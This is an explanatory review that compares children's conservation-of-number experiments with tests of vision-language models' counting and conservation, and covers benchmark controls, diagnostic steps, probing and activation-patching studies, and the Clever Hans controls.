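A person who counts eight coins and then spreads them across a table doesn't have to count them again, because they know that moving the coins doesn't change how many there are. This knowledge is called conservation of number. Jia and colleagues checked whether models reach the same total when they count dots in two directions, but a model can do that without knowing in advance that the totals must agree. Psychologists have tested conservation in children since the 1940s, and many of their arguments about what the test measures also apply to VLMs.

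### Piaget's two rows

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised the standard test. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, describes a version with 10 red and 10 blue checkers. The experimenter lays them out in two rows of equal length, with each red checker next to a blue one, and the child agrees that the rows have the same number. The experimenter then spreads out the red checkers while the child watches and asks again. A five-year-old typically says that the longer row has more, while an eight-year-old says, as an adult would, that the rows still have the same number.

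Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, report that researchers have replicated this error widely and that nobody seriously doubts it. Researchers disagree about what it means. Le Corre and Carey (2008), in *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations of small sets of individuals*, recount that Piaget took it as evidence that children have no concept of number until about six. He thought younger children lacked the necessary logical abilities, including reversibility, which here means mentally undoing the spreading and seeing that the rows would match again.

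Piaget also held that the concept of number grows out of the ability to classify things and put them in order. In a standard test of classification, a researcher asks a child whether a bouquet of six roses and four tulips has more roses or more flowers. Gelman and Baillargeon point out that most children conserve number by six or seven but don't fully understand such questions until nine or ten. If classification were a foundation for number, children should understand these questions first. Piaget later gave up this account.

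The error could also have little to do with logic. A child may know that spreading the checkers doesn't change how many there are but misunderstand what the experimenter wants, or may compare the lengths of the rows because counting two rows of ten is too much work.

### A short row of six

Mehler and Bever (1967), in *Cognitive Capacity of Very Young Children*, tested over 200 children aged from two years four months to four years seven months. Earlier researchers had left out children under four because they assumed these children would do even worse.

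Each child first saw two equal rows of four. The experimenter then added two items to one row and pushed it together, so that a short row of six lay next to a longer row of four. When the items were clay pellets, the child had to say which row had more. When they were M&M sweets, the experimenter told the child to take the row they wanted to eat.

The 23 youngest children, all under two years eight months, correctly said which row had more pellets every time and took the row with more sweets 81 percent of the time. Performance was worst just before the fourth birthday and recovered by about four and a half. The decline was significant for the pellets but not for the sweets. Mehler and Bever suggest that children learn at around three that longer rows usually have more, and then rely on this rule too much until they learn to check it by counting.

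This tested whether children judge by number when the longer row has fewer items. It was not strictly a test of conservation, because the number changed. A child could also have picked whichever row the experimenter had just added to.

Another possible explanation is that two-year-olds like short, dense rows. As a control, Mehler and Bever showed 16 of the youngest children a row of six that was longer than the row of four. The children chose the six in 22 of 32 responses, or 69 percent. If they had only been choosing short rows, they would mostly have chosen the four. They still did worse than in the main experiment, which suggests they weren't going by number alone. Most likely, they had some sense of number and also some preference for the denser row.

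Beilin (1968), in *Cognitive Capacities of Young Children*, did not confirm Mehler and Bever's finding. His subjects, aged from three years to four years seven months, responded correctly when he added objects and could judge which of two arrays had more. They failed when the objects were out of line or when he had moved them. However, his youngest subjects were older than the two-year-olds who had done best in Mehler and Bever's study, so he did not test the most surprising part of their result.

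Condry and Spelke, in *The Development of Language and Abstract Concepts*, also moved the objects in their study of three-year-olds who understood only "one" or "two". When an experimenter labelled a set "eight" and left it alone, the children knew that it was still eight. They failed to judge that "eight" still applied after the objects had moved, or that it stopped applying when the number changed. Together, the two failures suggest that the children had not yet linked "eight" to an exact number. The failure with moved objects alone could also have meant that they thought rearrangement changes number.

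### Asking twice, and a naughty teddy

In Piaget's procedure, the experimenter asks the same question before and after the rearrangement, according to a teaching handout by ShortCutsTV (2011). Rose and Blank (1974) suspected that repeating the question, like some follow-up questions in Give-N, makes children think their first answer was wrong, according to Vaia's study-site article *Conservation of Number Piaget*. When they asked only once, after the rearrangement, children made fewer errors.

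Samuel and Bryant then compared three versions of the task, which the ShortCutsTV handout describes. One group was asked both questions, a second was asked only the later question, and a third saw only the rearranged objects. The one-question group again did better than the two-question group, though its youngest children still made many errors. It also did better than the group that saw only the final layout. This means the children asked one question used what they had seen before the change, as a child who understands conservation should, rather than just comparing the final rows. Number was the easiest of the quantities tested.

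When an adult deliberately moves a row and then asks about it, a child may assume that the move matters. McGarrigle and Donaldson (1974) therefore had a "naughty teddy" disarrange the row as if by accident. According to Vaia's *McGarrigle and Donaldson Naughty Teddy*, 80 Edinburgh children aged between four years two months and six years three months took part, and each did both the deliberate and the accidental versions.

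A demonstration by JoVE, which publishes filmed experiments, shows how large the effect can be. Before and after one row changes, the experimenter asks whether one row has more or both have the same number.

In the deliberate version, the experimenter says "Now, watch me" and pushes one row together. In the accidental version, as described in the JoVE script, a toy bear comes out to "spoil the game" and does the same. After the deliberate change, 12 percent of answers were correct, compared with 62 percent after the accidental one.

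The teddy may also help children answer correctly without understanding conservation, because a child who is watching the bear may not notice what happened to the row and may just repeat "the same". If "the same" is always correct, the test can't distinguish that child from one who understands conservation. *Modeling the child's development of cardinality* (Cara, 1990) reviews several replications, including some that asked children to justify their answers, and tabulates results from a 1979 study by Light and colleagues that used both equal and unequal rows. Unequal rows identify a child who always answers "the same", but not one who repeats the first answer, because the row that had more at the start still has more at the end. To identify that child, the experimenter needs a non-conserving control, which is a trial where an item is added or removed during the change.

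### ConserveBench

In *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation Without Understanding More-or-Less*, Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2024) gave Piaget's tasks to five VLMs (three GPT-4 models, CogVLM2 and BLIP-2). Their test, ConserveBench, has 365 items on number, length, solid quantity and liquid volume.

In the transformation items, the model receives three pictures. In the number items, these show two aligned rows, then fingers moving one row, then that row spread out. The prompt describes them as a continuous process. Other items, which cover only number and length, have a single picture like the last of the three.

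GPT-4o answered 97 percent of the transformation items correctly but only 22 percent of the 95 single-picture number items. Whenever it got a number item wrong, it chose the denser row, whereas children choose the longer one. Luo and colleagues conclude that VLMs can understand that an operation is reversible without understanding more and less.

Both halves of that conclusion are uncertain. The single-picture failures may come from poor counting. Growing AI Like a Child reports on the project's website that VLMs counted three trapezoids correctly but miscounted sets of 4 to 13. A model that cannot determine how many items are in each row will get the comparison wrong even if it interprets "more" correctly.

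The high score on the transformation items has a different problem. GPT-4o usually misjudged the final picture when shown it alone, so it probably did not get its correct answers by comparing the final rows. It may have inferred that moving things doesn't change their number, or it may have answered "the same" whenever it saw a set-up like Piaget's, which was presumably in its training data. Luo and colleagues describe no control items in which the number changes, and without them the two explanations predict the same score.

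### The controls in ConservationBench

Many of the same researchers added controls two years later. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, present ConservationBench, which has 192 videos of quantities that stay the same and 192 matched controls in which they change. Each of the four properties has 48 videos of each kind:

| Property | Conserving video | Non-conserving control |
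|---|---|---|
| Number | one of two equal rows of coins spreads out | the row spreads out and gains one coin |
| Length | one of two equal straws moves | the straw moves and changes length |
| Volume | all the liquid goes into a different glass | some liquid stays behind |
| Size | a lump of playdough changes shape | some playdough stays in the hand |

The models saw between 3 and 16 frames from each video. For number, the question was whether the upper row in the final image had as many coins as the lower row, and the models could answer "the same", that the upper row had more, or that the lower row had more. Luo and colleagues varied the number of frames, how they chose them and the wording of the prompt, which gave 23,040 trials.

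They tested 112 VLMs. Most were open models from families such as InternVL, Qwen-VL, LLaVA and Phi, with 1 to 76 billion parameters. The commercial models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision. Six people who answered a sample of the questions were right 98.35 percent of the time.

Models that did better on the conserving videos tended to do worse on the controls, with a correlation of −0.51. This is what we would expect if models differ mainly in how readily they answer "the same". Suppose a model ignores the pictures, answers "the same" with probability s, and otherwise picks one of the two rows at random. Its expected scores are:

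- conserving videos: s
- controls: (1 − s) ÷ 2
- average of the two: (1 + s) ÷ 4

As s rises, the first score goes up and the second goes down. If all 112 models behaved like this, the correlation would be −1.

The result undermines the claim that VLMs know conservation, because a score of 97 percent without controls may reflect little more than a high s. GPT-4o was not among the 112 models, so the result does not show that it lacked this knowledge.

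### Scoring in pairs

The average is also a poor summary, because a model that always answers "the same" averages 50 percent, more than it would get by guessing among the three options. Luo and colleagues therefore also report a stricter score, which requires a model to get both a conserving video and its matched control right. A model that ignores the pictures and answers "the same" with probability s gets a pair right with probability s × (1 − s) ÷ 2, which is at most 12.5 percent.

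The table shows the scores that simple strategies would get. The two strategies based on row length apply only to the number videos, where the row that gains a coin is also the longer one.

| Strategy | Conserving | Controls | Average | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "the same" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guess among the three options | 33% | 33% | 33% | 11% |
| "The same" half the time, otherwise a random row | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
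| Always the longer row | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| "The same" half the time, otherwise the longer row | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Luo and colleagues set chance for the pair scores at 33.3 percent and find only three models above it. But 33.3 percent is the chance of guessing a single video correctly. A model that guesses independently on each video gets both right in 1 pair out of 9, or 11 percent. By that standard, 27 of the 112 models did better than guessing, and 25 scored above the 12.5 percent that a model could reach while ignoring the pictures. Most of the models still showed no sign of telling the two kinds of video apart.

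The next table gives results for some of the models across all four properties. The fourth column shows what a model that ignored the pictures would score on the controls if it had the same score on the conserving videos.

| Model | Conserving | Controls | Controls if it ignored the pictures | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 44% | 3% | 41% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | 83% | 46% | 9% | 38% |
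| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 45% | 12% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 36% | 4% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 65% | 52% | 18% | 31% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| InternVL-Chat-V1-2-Plus | 1% | 52% | 50% | 0.3% |
| People | 99% | 98% | 1% | 97% |

InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO nearly always answered "the same". It has the highest conserving score of any model and ranks 20th of 112 by average accuracy, although it got almost no pairs right. InternVL-Chat-V1-2-Plus almost never answered "the same", and its scores fit the formula about as well.

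Gemini 2.5 Pro often wrongly answered "the same", but it got 44 percent of the controls right, compared with the 3 percent or so expected from a model that ignored the pictures. Luo and colleagues attribute the models' success largely to a bias towards "the same". That describes the small models well, but the best ones clearly used information from the pictures.

The effect of model size supports the same conclusion. Among the models with known parameter counts, size explained only 2 percent of the variation in conserving scores but 24 percent of the variation in control scores, which were higher for larger models. It seems more likely that larger models are somewhat better at noticing a real change than that they have a growing bias against "the same", as Luo and colleagues suggest. Such a bias alone should also have lowered the conserving scores, which did not fall with size.

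All of these commercial models date from 2025, and no scores on this test seem to be available for their successors. The table is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

### Questions about blank pictures

To find out where the preference for "the same" comes from, Luo and colleagues tested 62 of the models with every frame replaced by a plain white image and the question unchanged. In a second version, they sent only the text. A model with no preference would choose "the same" a third of the time in both versions.

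| Group of items | "The same" with white images | "The same" with text only |
|---|---|---|
| "Same" | 85.7% | 73.7% |
| "More" | 71.5% | 69.1% |
| "Less" | 75.4% | 68.2% |

The paper defines these groups in two ways. The main text groups items by their correct answer, which would mean that models answered "the same" on 85.7 percent of conserving items without seeing them. The figure caption groups items by the answer the models gave when they saw the real frames.

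The caption is more likely to be right. Once the frames are white, a conserving item and its control have the same question and the same pictures, so the correct answer cannot affect the response. If the groups were based on correct answers, the models should have answered "the same" about as often on the controls as on the conserving items, but they did so at least ten percentage points less often. Grouping the items by the models' earlier answers explains the gap, since a model that tends to answer "the same" with real frames will probably do so with white ones as well.

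On either account, the models answered "the same" about 70 percent of the time or more when they were shown no coins. The white images are an imperfect control, because two empty rows do have the same number of coins. The text-only version avoids this problem, and the models still strongly preferred "the same" there.

Luo and colleagues go further and argue that real pictures interfere with the models' answers, because accuracy on the conserving items was only about 60 percent with real frames but 85.7 percent with white ones. If the caption is right, these figures describe different sets of items and are not comparable. A drop in "same" answers also does not necessarily show interference, because a model that starts to use the pictures will sometimes misread them, and every misreading on a conserving item lowers its accuracy.

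Forcing a choice could also exaggerate the preference for "same", so Luo and colleagues gave ten of the models the option "I don't know". Models that answered "same" more often without pictures still tended to have higher conserving scores (a correlation of 0.59 for white images). However, the paper doesn't report how often the models chose "I don't know", which would have been a more direct check.

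### Number on its own

Most published scores combine all four properties, which makes them hard to interpret as evidence about number. Children acquire each kind of conservation at a different age. According to Gelman and Baillargeon, Piaget placed conservation of number at age six or seven, mass at eight and weight at ten.

The properties also require different information. To judge volume or size, a model has to know whether any liquid or playdough stayed behind. For number, the final frame is enough, because every coin is visible and the question is about that frame. A model can get all the number items right by counting the coins, without knowing that rearrangement leaves number unchanged. This makes it unsurprising that extra frames did not help with number and length.

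Scores for number alone come from two follow-up experiments by Luo and colleagues. In one, they gave 12 models a definition of conservation before each question. In the other, they tested Cosmos Reason, a model with extra training on physical common sense.

| Property | 12 models, conserving | 12 models, controls | Cosmos Reason, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 86.3% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Length | 79.5% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
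| Volume | 68.1% | 12.8% | 22.9% |
| Size | 74.2% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

The models did worst on the controls for number, even though a single frame is enough to judge number. The definition of conservation that Luo and colleagues included to rule out a misunderstanding of the task may have lowered these scores. It describes conservation as the understanding that quantities "remain invariant under transformation", which almost gives away the answer to the conserving items and suggests the wrong answer for the controls.

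The number controls are also subtle, since each row starts with three to eight coins and the control adds only one. An adult with a w of 0.2 who estimated without counting would pick the larger row 84 percent of the time for 3 against 4 coins, but only 66 percent for 8 against 9. A model that cannot count the coins exactly may well answer "the same". That would be a counting error, as the errors on ConserveBench's single-picture items may have been.

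But poor counting doesn't fully explain a score of 1.4 percent. The 12 models gave an answer other than "the same" on about 14 percent of the conserving number items. If they had done this just as often on the controls and picked a row at random, they would have got about 7 percent right. So either they answered "the same" even more often when a coin had been added, or they usually picked the shorter row. Picking the shorter row would fit GPT-4o's preference for denser rows, but Luo and colleagues do not break down the wrong answers on the number items.

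These models fail differently from children. A four-year-old who judges number by length would get every conserving number item wrong and every number control right, since the row with the extra coin is always longer. The models did nearly the opposite, getting most conserving items right and most controls wrong, so either score alone would give a misleading comparison with the four-year-old.

### A stricter test of number

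Adding one more kind of trial would fix a weakness in the number items. In ConservationBench, a coin is only ever added to the row that spreads out, so length always points to the right answer on the controls. A tester could also remove a coin from that row:

| Change to the upper row | Correct answer | Strategy that gets it right |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads out | the same | always "the same" |
| Spreads out and gains a coin | upper row | always the longer row |
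| Spreads out and loses a coin | lower row | always the denser row |

Each simple strategy now gets one trial in three right. If the tester scores the three trials as a set, a model that switches at random between these strategies will get at most 1 set in 27 right, the rate expected from guessing.

A model could still pass by counting. Jia and colleagues found that Gemini 3.7 Flash could count up to about 150 dots, so it should be able to count eight or nine coins in a row. To test whether the model knows that moving the coins leaves their number unchanged, the tester has to hide the final arrangement. The video could show two equal rows of coins going into two lidded boxes. A hand then shakes one box, adds a coin or takes one out, without revealing the coins inside. The model has to work out the answer from the fact that the rows started equal and from what happened to the box.

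The boxes also remove the misleading difference in length that makes Piaget's task hard for children. A tester should therefore use both versions with the same model. If the model passes with boxes but fails with open rows, it can make the inference but doesn't rely on it when the rows look unequal. If it passes only with open rows, it is probably counting.

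## Working out why a model failed

A VLM that overlooks the added coin in a conservation test may not understand conservation, or it may have miscounted a row of nine coins. Both faults produce the same wrong answer, so a tester has to find the step that went wrong to tell them apart.

### When a failure is not a lack of ability

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) asks when a difference between human and machine behaviour reflects a deep difference in ability and when it is only superficial. A machine may have an ability and still fail because something about the test keeps it from showing that ability. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* traces many such obstacles to the way researchers administer a task to people and to machines. The mismatched coordinate scales in Jia and colleagues' pilot were one such obstacle.

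However, people can use this argument to defend any claim. Someone who believes that a model can count can blame the resolution, then the prompt, then the answer format, and never accept a result as evidence against that belief. The excuse deserves attention only if the person making it names the obstacle and predicts what will happen when the tester removes it. Le Corre and colleagues tested an excuse of this kind with their easy puppet task, and most of the children who had failed Give-N also failed the puppet task.

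Removing an obstacle can also do part of the task for the model. If a VLM counts apples correctly only when software marks each one, the improvement shows where the fault lies, but the model still can't count apples by itself.

### Five places where a count can go wrong

To answer "how many?" by counting, a model has to identify what to count, detect the items, tell them apart, keep track of which ones it has counted, and turn the result into a number word. Each step has a control that makes that step easier and changes the rest of the task as little as possible.

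| Step | Control | Result that points to this step |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the items | Show each item alone, at the same size and in the same place. Then enlarge the whole picture. | The model misses single items, or its errors disappear in the larger picture. |
| Keeping them apart | Move the items apart without changing their number or size. | Accuracy rises once the items no longer touch or crowd each other. |
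| Tracking the count | Have software mark the items correctly, one at a time, while the model gives the running total. | The model is right with the software's marks but skips or repeats items with its own. |
| Finding the number word | Ask the model whether two sets match in number. | The model can tell 12 items from 11 and from 13 but gives the wrong number for 12. |
| Understanding the question | Reword the question, and also ask it about sets of two or three. | The errors change with the wording, or the model counts the wrong things even in tiny sets. |

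The tag errors that Jia and colleagues recorded are evidence about tracking. Replacing the picture with a blank image shows whether the model's answer depends on the picture.

The matching test has to use sets that differ by one, because a rough sense of amount is enough to tell 12 from 20. Che and colleagues tried another way of measuring how precise a model's sense of quantity is, by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture contained K objects, for every K from 0 to 100. The numbers it said "yes" to formed a narrow band for simple scenes and a wide, irregular band for difficult ones. A wide band suggests that the quantity was already vague before the model had to choose a word for it, although the test doesn't bypass number words, because the question contains a numeral.

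### Telling the items apart

An early explanation of VLMs' counting errors concerned the second step. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) attributed the errors to the binding problem, which is the difficulty of keeping each object's features together when the same resources represent several objects at once. People also make binding errors when they have to answer quickly. For example, they may report a red square in a picture that contains only a green square and a red circle. With more time, they avoid such errors by attending to one object at a time.

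Campbell and colleagues tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on visual search, with 4 to 50 distracting shapes. All four were perfect at detecting a green circle among red ones, however many there were. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90 percent with five shapes and fell substantially as the number grew. Poor visibility alone would probably have lowered accuracy on both searches.

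The models also counted 1 to 20 objects. Accuracy was high up to about five and dropped sharply from six. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues argue that similar objects interfere with each other more because they rely on the same resources. The binding account explains this result less well than it explains visual search, because swapping features between two identical red circles leaves both unchanged. The prompt also asked the models to describe each object before giving the total, and objects with different names are easier to list.

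Another of their tests suggests a useful control, which is to split the material into separate images. In an analogy task with three pairs of shapes, GPT-4V identified all the features correctly on 85 percent of trials when the pairs shared one image, and on 100 percent when each pair had its own image. A tester who copies this should make sure the shapes are the same size in both versions after the model resizes the images. Otherwise, the shapes in the separate images may just be easier to see.

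### Taking the items one at a time

*Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods and colleagues, 2025) shifts the emphasis to the third step, proposing that VLMs are poor at examining the parts of an image one after another. The test images showed one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or overlapping by 60 to 80 percent, and either the same colour or different colours. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL) counted the shapes both with a plain prompt and with a prompt to count them one at a time. Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) received only the second prompt.

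| Shapes | People | Four models, plain prompt | Same models, one at a time | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one colour | 98.7% | 85.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Separate, different colours | 98.5% | 91.3% | 96.0% | 99.7% |
| Overlapping, one colour | 69.9% | 43.9% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Overlapping, different colours | 71.8% | 61.7% | 61.1% | 72.1% |

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. The best protection against it is to measure people on the same pictures, as Budny and colleagues did. They write that people sustained their accuracy across the conditions, but overlap lowered people's accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. With overlapping shapes of different colours, the reasoning models did as well as people on average.

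That average doesn't show the large difference between people and the reasoning models at eight shapes. On pictures with eight overlapping shapes of different colours, people were right 74 percent of the time, about the same as across all set sizes, while the reasoning models fell to 29 percent.

The two prompts give the cleanest comparison because the same four models answered both. Asking the models to count shapes one at a time raised accuracy by four or five points for separate shapes but did not raise it for overlapping ones. Losing track during the count may therefore have caused some of the errors with separate shapes. Most errors with overlapping shapes probably arose earlier, when the model had to distinguish one shape from the next.

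Budny and colleagues think that different colours help because they give the model a way to refer to each shape. If so, colour should help most when the model lists the shapes. But for overlapping shapes, different colours added 18 points with the plain prompt and 20 with the listing prompt. The models may have listed the shapes without being asked, but the similar gains fit better with the idea that colour makes the shapes easier to separate.

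In a further test, o3 had tools for cropping and rotating images. It was right on all 100 pictures with eight separate shapes, but when the shapes overlapped, it was right on only 10 percent of pictures with one colour and 28 percent of those with different colours. The reasoning models without tools scored about the same on overlapping shapes. This supports the idea that o3 needed help with tracking only when the shapes were separate. But the ChatGPT interface may also have let o3 run code, and a script that counts separate patches of colour would succeed and fail on much the same pictures.

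Budny and colleagues' main evidence is a correlation of −0.97 between people's reaction times and the models' accuracy. This only weakly supports their explanation, because almost anything that makes counting harder would slow people down and lower a model's score.

### Looking for the number inside the model

Behavioural tests are the only option for most commercial models. With an open model, researchers can also train a probe on the internal activations. A linear probe for the numbers one to nine has a list of weights for each number. It multiplies the activations by each number's weights, adds up the products for that number, and picks the number with the highest total.

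Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the layers of the models they had tested with NumerosityVLM. The probes could decode number early in the vision encoder of both the stronger and weaker models. The stronger models kept this information in the later layers of the language model, while the weaker ones lost much of it there. Fu and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational.

The early signal may reflect total area rather than number, though. The probes were trained on dots of a fixed size, so total area rose with number, and a probe could get the right answer from area alone. The activations were also averaged over all the image patches, and this average shifts as dots cover more of the picture. Applying the same probe to pictures where the dots always have a total area of 250,000 pixels could test this. A probe that relies on area would output 100 for every picture, because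 100 of the original dots cover that area.

Che and colleagues averaged only the tokens that covered the objects, so adding more objects does not automatically change the average. Their probe's accuracy started low and rose steeply between layers 15 and 23 of the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The different averaging probably explains much of the disagreement about where number first appears. Che and colleagues also warn that, with simple synthetic pictures, a linear probe can exceed 99 percent accuracy before the model has processed the input. A tester should therefore train the same probe on the raw pixels and report how much better it does on the activations.

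El-Shangiti and colleagues probed the activations at the last token of the prompt, which are more relevant because the model generates its answer from them. They trained one set of probes to predict the true count, another to predict the model's answer, and a third to predict whether that answer was wrong. Most types of probe for the true count had an F1 score above 0.8 (F1 combines the rates of misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The performance of these probes levelled off at earlier layers than that of the probes for the model's answer, and the two sets relied on largely different directions in the activations. They conclude, mainly from these results, that the right count is often present in the activations even when the model answers wrongly.

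The error probes support this less than they seem to. On InternVL2-1B they had an F1 above 0.9, but that model was wrong about 74 percent of the time. If F1 treats errors as the class to detect, a probe that labeled every answer as wrong would score about 0.85. A probe could do better by flagging large sets, which models tend to miscount, even if it had no information about the correct number.

### Why a model may not use what a probe finds

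A probe is trained separately from the model and given the right answers, so it can learn to convert area or a scattered pattern into a number even if the model never does. Later layers may also never use the part of the activations that the probe reads, or they may rely on information already extracted from an earlier layer.

Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrated this gap in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a 12-layer vision network they had trained to count up to ten black shapes with 100 percent accuracy. They compared linear probes with activation patching, which Che and colleagues also used and which swaps the network's internal states between two pictures.

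| Part of the network | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | poorly | yes |
| Object tokens, final layers | yes, over 90% | no |
| Summary token, middle layers | yes, about 90% | no |
| Summary token, final layers | yes | yes |

This network produces its answer from the summary token. The object tokens in the final layers carried an accurate count that had no effect on the output. In the middle layers, copying the state of one object from a two-object picture into a one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the probe recovered little there. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a part of the network is irrelevant. These results come from a small network and 20 pairs of pictures, but a single clear case is enough to show that the information a probe can decode can differ from the information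 the network uses.

### Changing the activations

An intervention can show that a model uses a particular piece of information. Pang and colleagues hid the tokens of up to five black stones from their small Go-board model. When they hid four or fewer, the model's answer fell by exactly that number almost every time. When they hid five, it did so in about three-quarters of cases. The model was therefore using the stone tokens to count.

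The researchers ran this intervention only on boards with at most 49 stones, where the model already counted correctly. The evidence for boards where it failed comes from probes. One probe classified whether each token contained a black stone, and the researchers added up its outputs. The total was correct up to 120 stones, which shows that the probe detected every stone, but the addition took place outside the model.

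Pang and colleagues attribute the failure to the link between quantities and number words. The small model's errors support this explanation. On boards with more stones than it had seen in training, it tended to output 49 (the highest number in its picture training), a small number such as 5 or 6, or nothing. In 74 percent of cases, counting stones and counting characters also relied on entirely different attention heads (the components that move information between tokens).

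The same explanation is less convincing for Qwen3-VL-32B, which Pang and colleagues tested on boards with up to 20 stones. Its accuracy dropped after five stones and approached zero by 15, while probes still detected the stones almost perfectly. But the small model was never trained on a picture paired with a number above 49, whereas Qwen3-VL's training data presumably included many pictures of 12 things labelled "twelve". Qwen3-VL's errors also spread widely around the true number, which looks more like a vague estimate than an exact count that the model has no word for. They did not intervene on this model to test which it was.

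El-Shangiti and colleagues did intervene on a failing model, InternVL2-1B. They pushed its activations away from its wrong answer and towards the true count:

new state = old state + α × r × d

Here d is the direction from the probe's weights for the model's answer to those for the true count, r is the typical size of the activations, and α sets the strength of the push. On one set of pictures, the push raised accuracy from about 27 to 46 percent. Pushing in random directions did not help and often lowered accuracy.

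This shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model already had the right count, because the researchers used the true count to choose the direction. A better control than a random direction would be to push the model towards a wrong number. If it is as easy to make the model answer 5 as 7 for a picture of seven objects, the intervention controls the output without showing what the model had computed. Even with a push towards the true count, more than half the answers on this set stayed wrong.

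El-Shangiti and colleagues also developed a correction method that does not need the true count. When an error probe predicted a mistake, they told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average and 15.6 at most. As in Give-N, this follow-up is a hint, because ruling out one wrong answer makes the next guess more likely to be right. The gain therefore doesn't prove that the model had the correct count all along.

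Che and colleagues patched individual attention heads and found that 43 of the 784 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a substantial effect on the answer. Some, mostly in layers 18 to 24, carried information from the image to the text. Others, in later layers, paid little attention to the image and built the answer from the output of earlier layers. Their method measures how strongly a change in the number shown in the picture affects the answer. It is good for tracing how a count reaches the answer, but it doesn't show where the count is lost when the model is wrong.

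### Where the studies place the fault

| Study | Items in the pictures | Where the researchers place the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | up to 20 objects, identical or varied | keeping items apart |
| Budny and colleagues | up to 8 shapes, separate or overlapping | examining items one after another |
| Fu and colleagues | up to 100 separate items | later layers of the language model |
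| Pang and colleagues | separate stones, aligned with the image tokens | linking quantity to a number word |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | up to 9 separate objects, mostly on a white background | getting from an internal count to the answer |
| Che and colleagues | up to 10 items in the main tests | internal states for larger sets overlap |

The studies agree that a model can fail even when its vision encoder has passed on enough information to find the items. They disagree about what goes wrong after that, partly because they used different pictures. Pang and colleagues made each stone match one image token, which almost removes the problems of seeing items and keeping them apart, so any remaining fault had to come later. Budny and colleagues made shapes overlap, which makes them harder to keep apart. Each account could be right for the pictures it was based on.

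Researchers disagree about whether a failing model has an exact total internally. Pang et al. and El-Shangiti et al. think it often does, whereas Che et al. describe an internal quantity that becomes less precise as sets grow. The behavioural evidence supports an imprecise quantity for larger sets, at least in Qwen3-VL. To show that an exact total exists, researchers would need a probe that still works when area no longer varies with number, and an intervention that makes the model use its own total without giving it the right answer.

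### One wrong answer, step by step

Suppose a VLM answers 10 for a picture of 12 identical blue buttons, some of which touch. One wrong answer could be a fluke, so the tester makes 100 similar pictures with 12 buttons each, and the model is right on 30 of them.

1. **Seeing:** The tester shows single buttons at the same size and in the same places. The model detects all of them, and enlarging the full pictures raises accuracy by only two points. Visibility is not the main problem.
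2. **Keeping apart:** The tester moves the buttons so that none touch, and accuracy rises from 30 to 55 percent. Touching buttons account for a large share of the errors.
3. **Tracking:** In the separated pictures, the model's own tags miss about one button in each. When software marks the buttons in turn, the model reaches the right total in 97 pictures. Sometimes the software marks the same button twice, so the model can't succeed just by giving the next number every time. Most of the remaining errors therefore come from losing track.
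4. **Finding the word:** The running totals show that the model can use "twelve" correctly. The tester then asks whether two separated sets match, using 12 against 11, 12 or 13 buttons, with as many matching pairs as non-matching ones. The model is right 56 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. There is no sign of an exact count behind the wrong word. A score of 95 percent would have pointed to the naming step instead.
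5. **Understanding the question:** Replacing "buttons" with "blue discs" changes accuracy by at most three points, and the model is right on every picture with two or three buttons. It seems to understand what to count.

The tester then returns to the original picture, showing it to the model 50 times as it is and 50 times with the touching buttons moved apart. The model answers correctly 8 times with the original and 31 times with the buttons separated, so touching buttons probably contributed to the original error. Firestone's argument supports the claim that this model can keep a running total up to 12 when software points out the buttons, but not the claim that it can count 12 touching buttons on its own.

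## Working out why a model succeeded

A model can produce a correct number without counting anything in the picture. If the VLM had answered 12 for the picture of 12 buttons, few testers would have asked how it got that answer. Clever Hans, the horse that tapped out answers with his hoof, is the classic case of a subject that passed number tests for the wrong reason.

### Two controls for a counting horse

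In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Hans, a horse, tapped the right number in 8 percent of 49 trials when no person could see the numeral on the card, and in 98 percent of 42 trials when the questioner knew it. To test counting, Pfungst turned his back while someone slid balls to one side of a frame. Hans failed all eight trials, but passed when Pfungst knew the number. Hans tapped 9 and later 14 for seven balls, which is too far off to be a miscount.

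To test addition, Pfungst and the horse's trainer, von Osten, each whispered one number to Hans, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When Pfungst repeated each sum immediately with the answer known, Hans got 29 right. Tiredness or a bad mood therefore cannot explain the failures.

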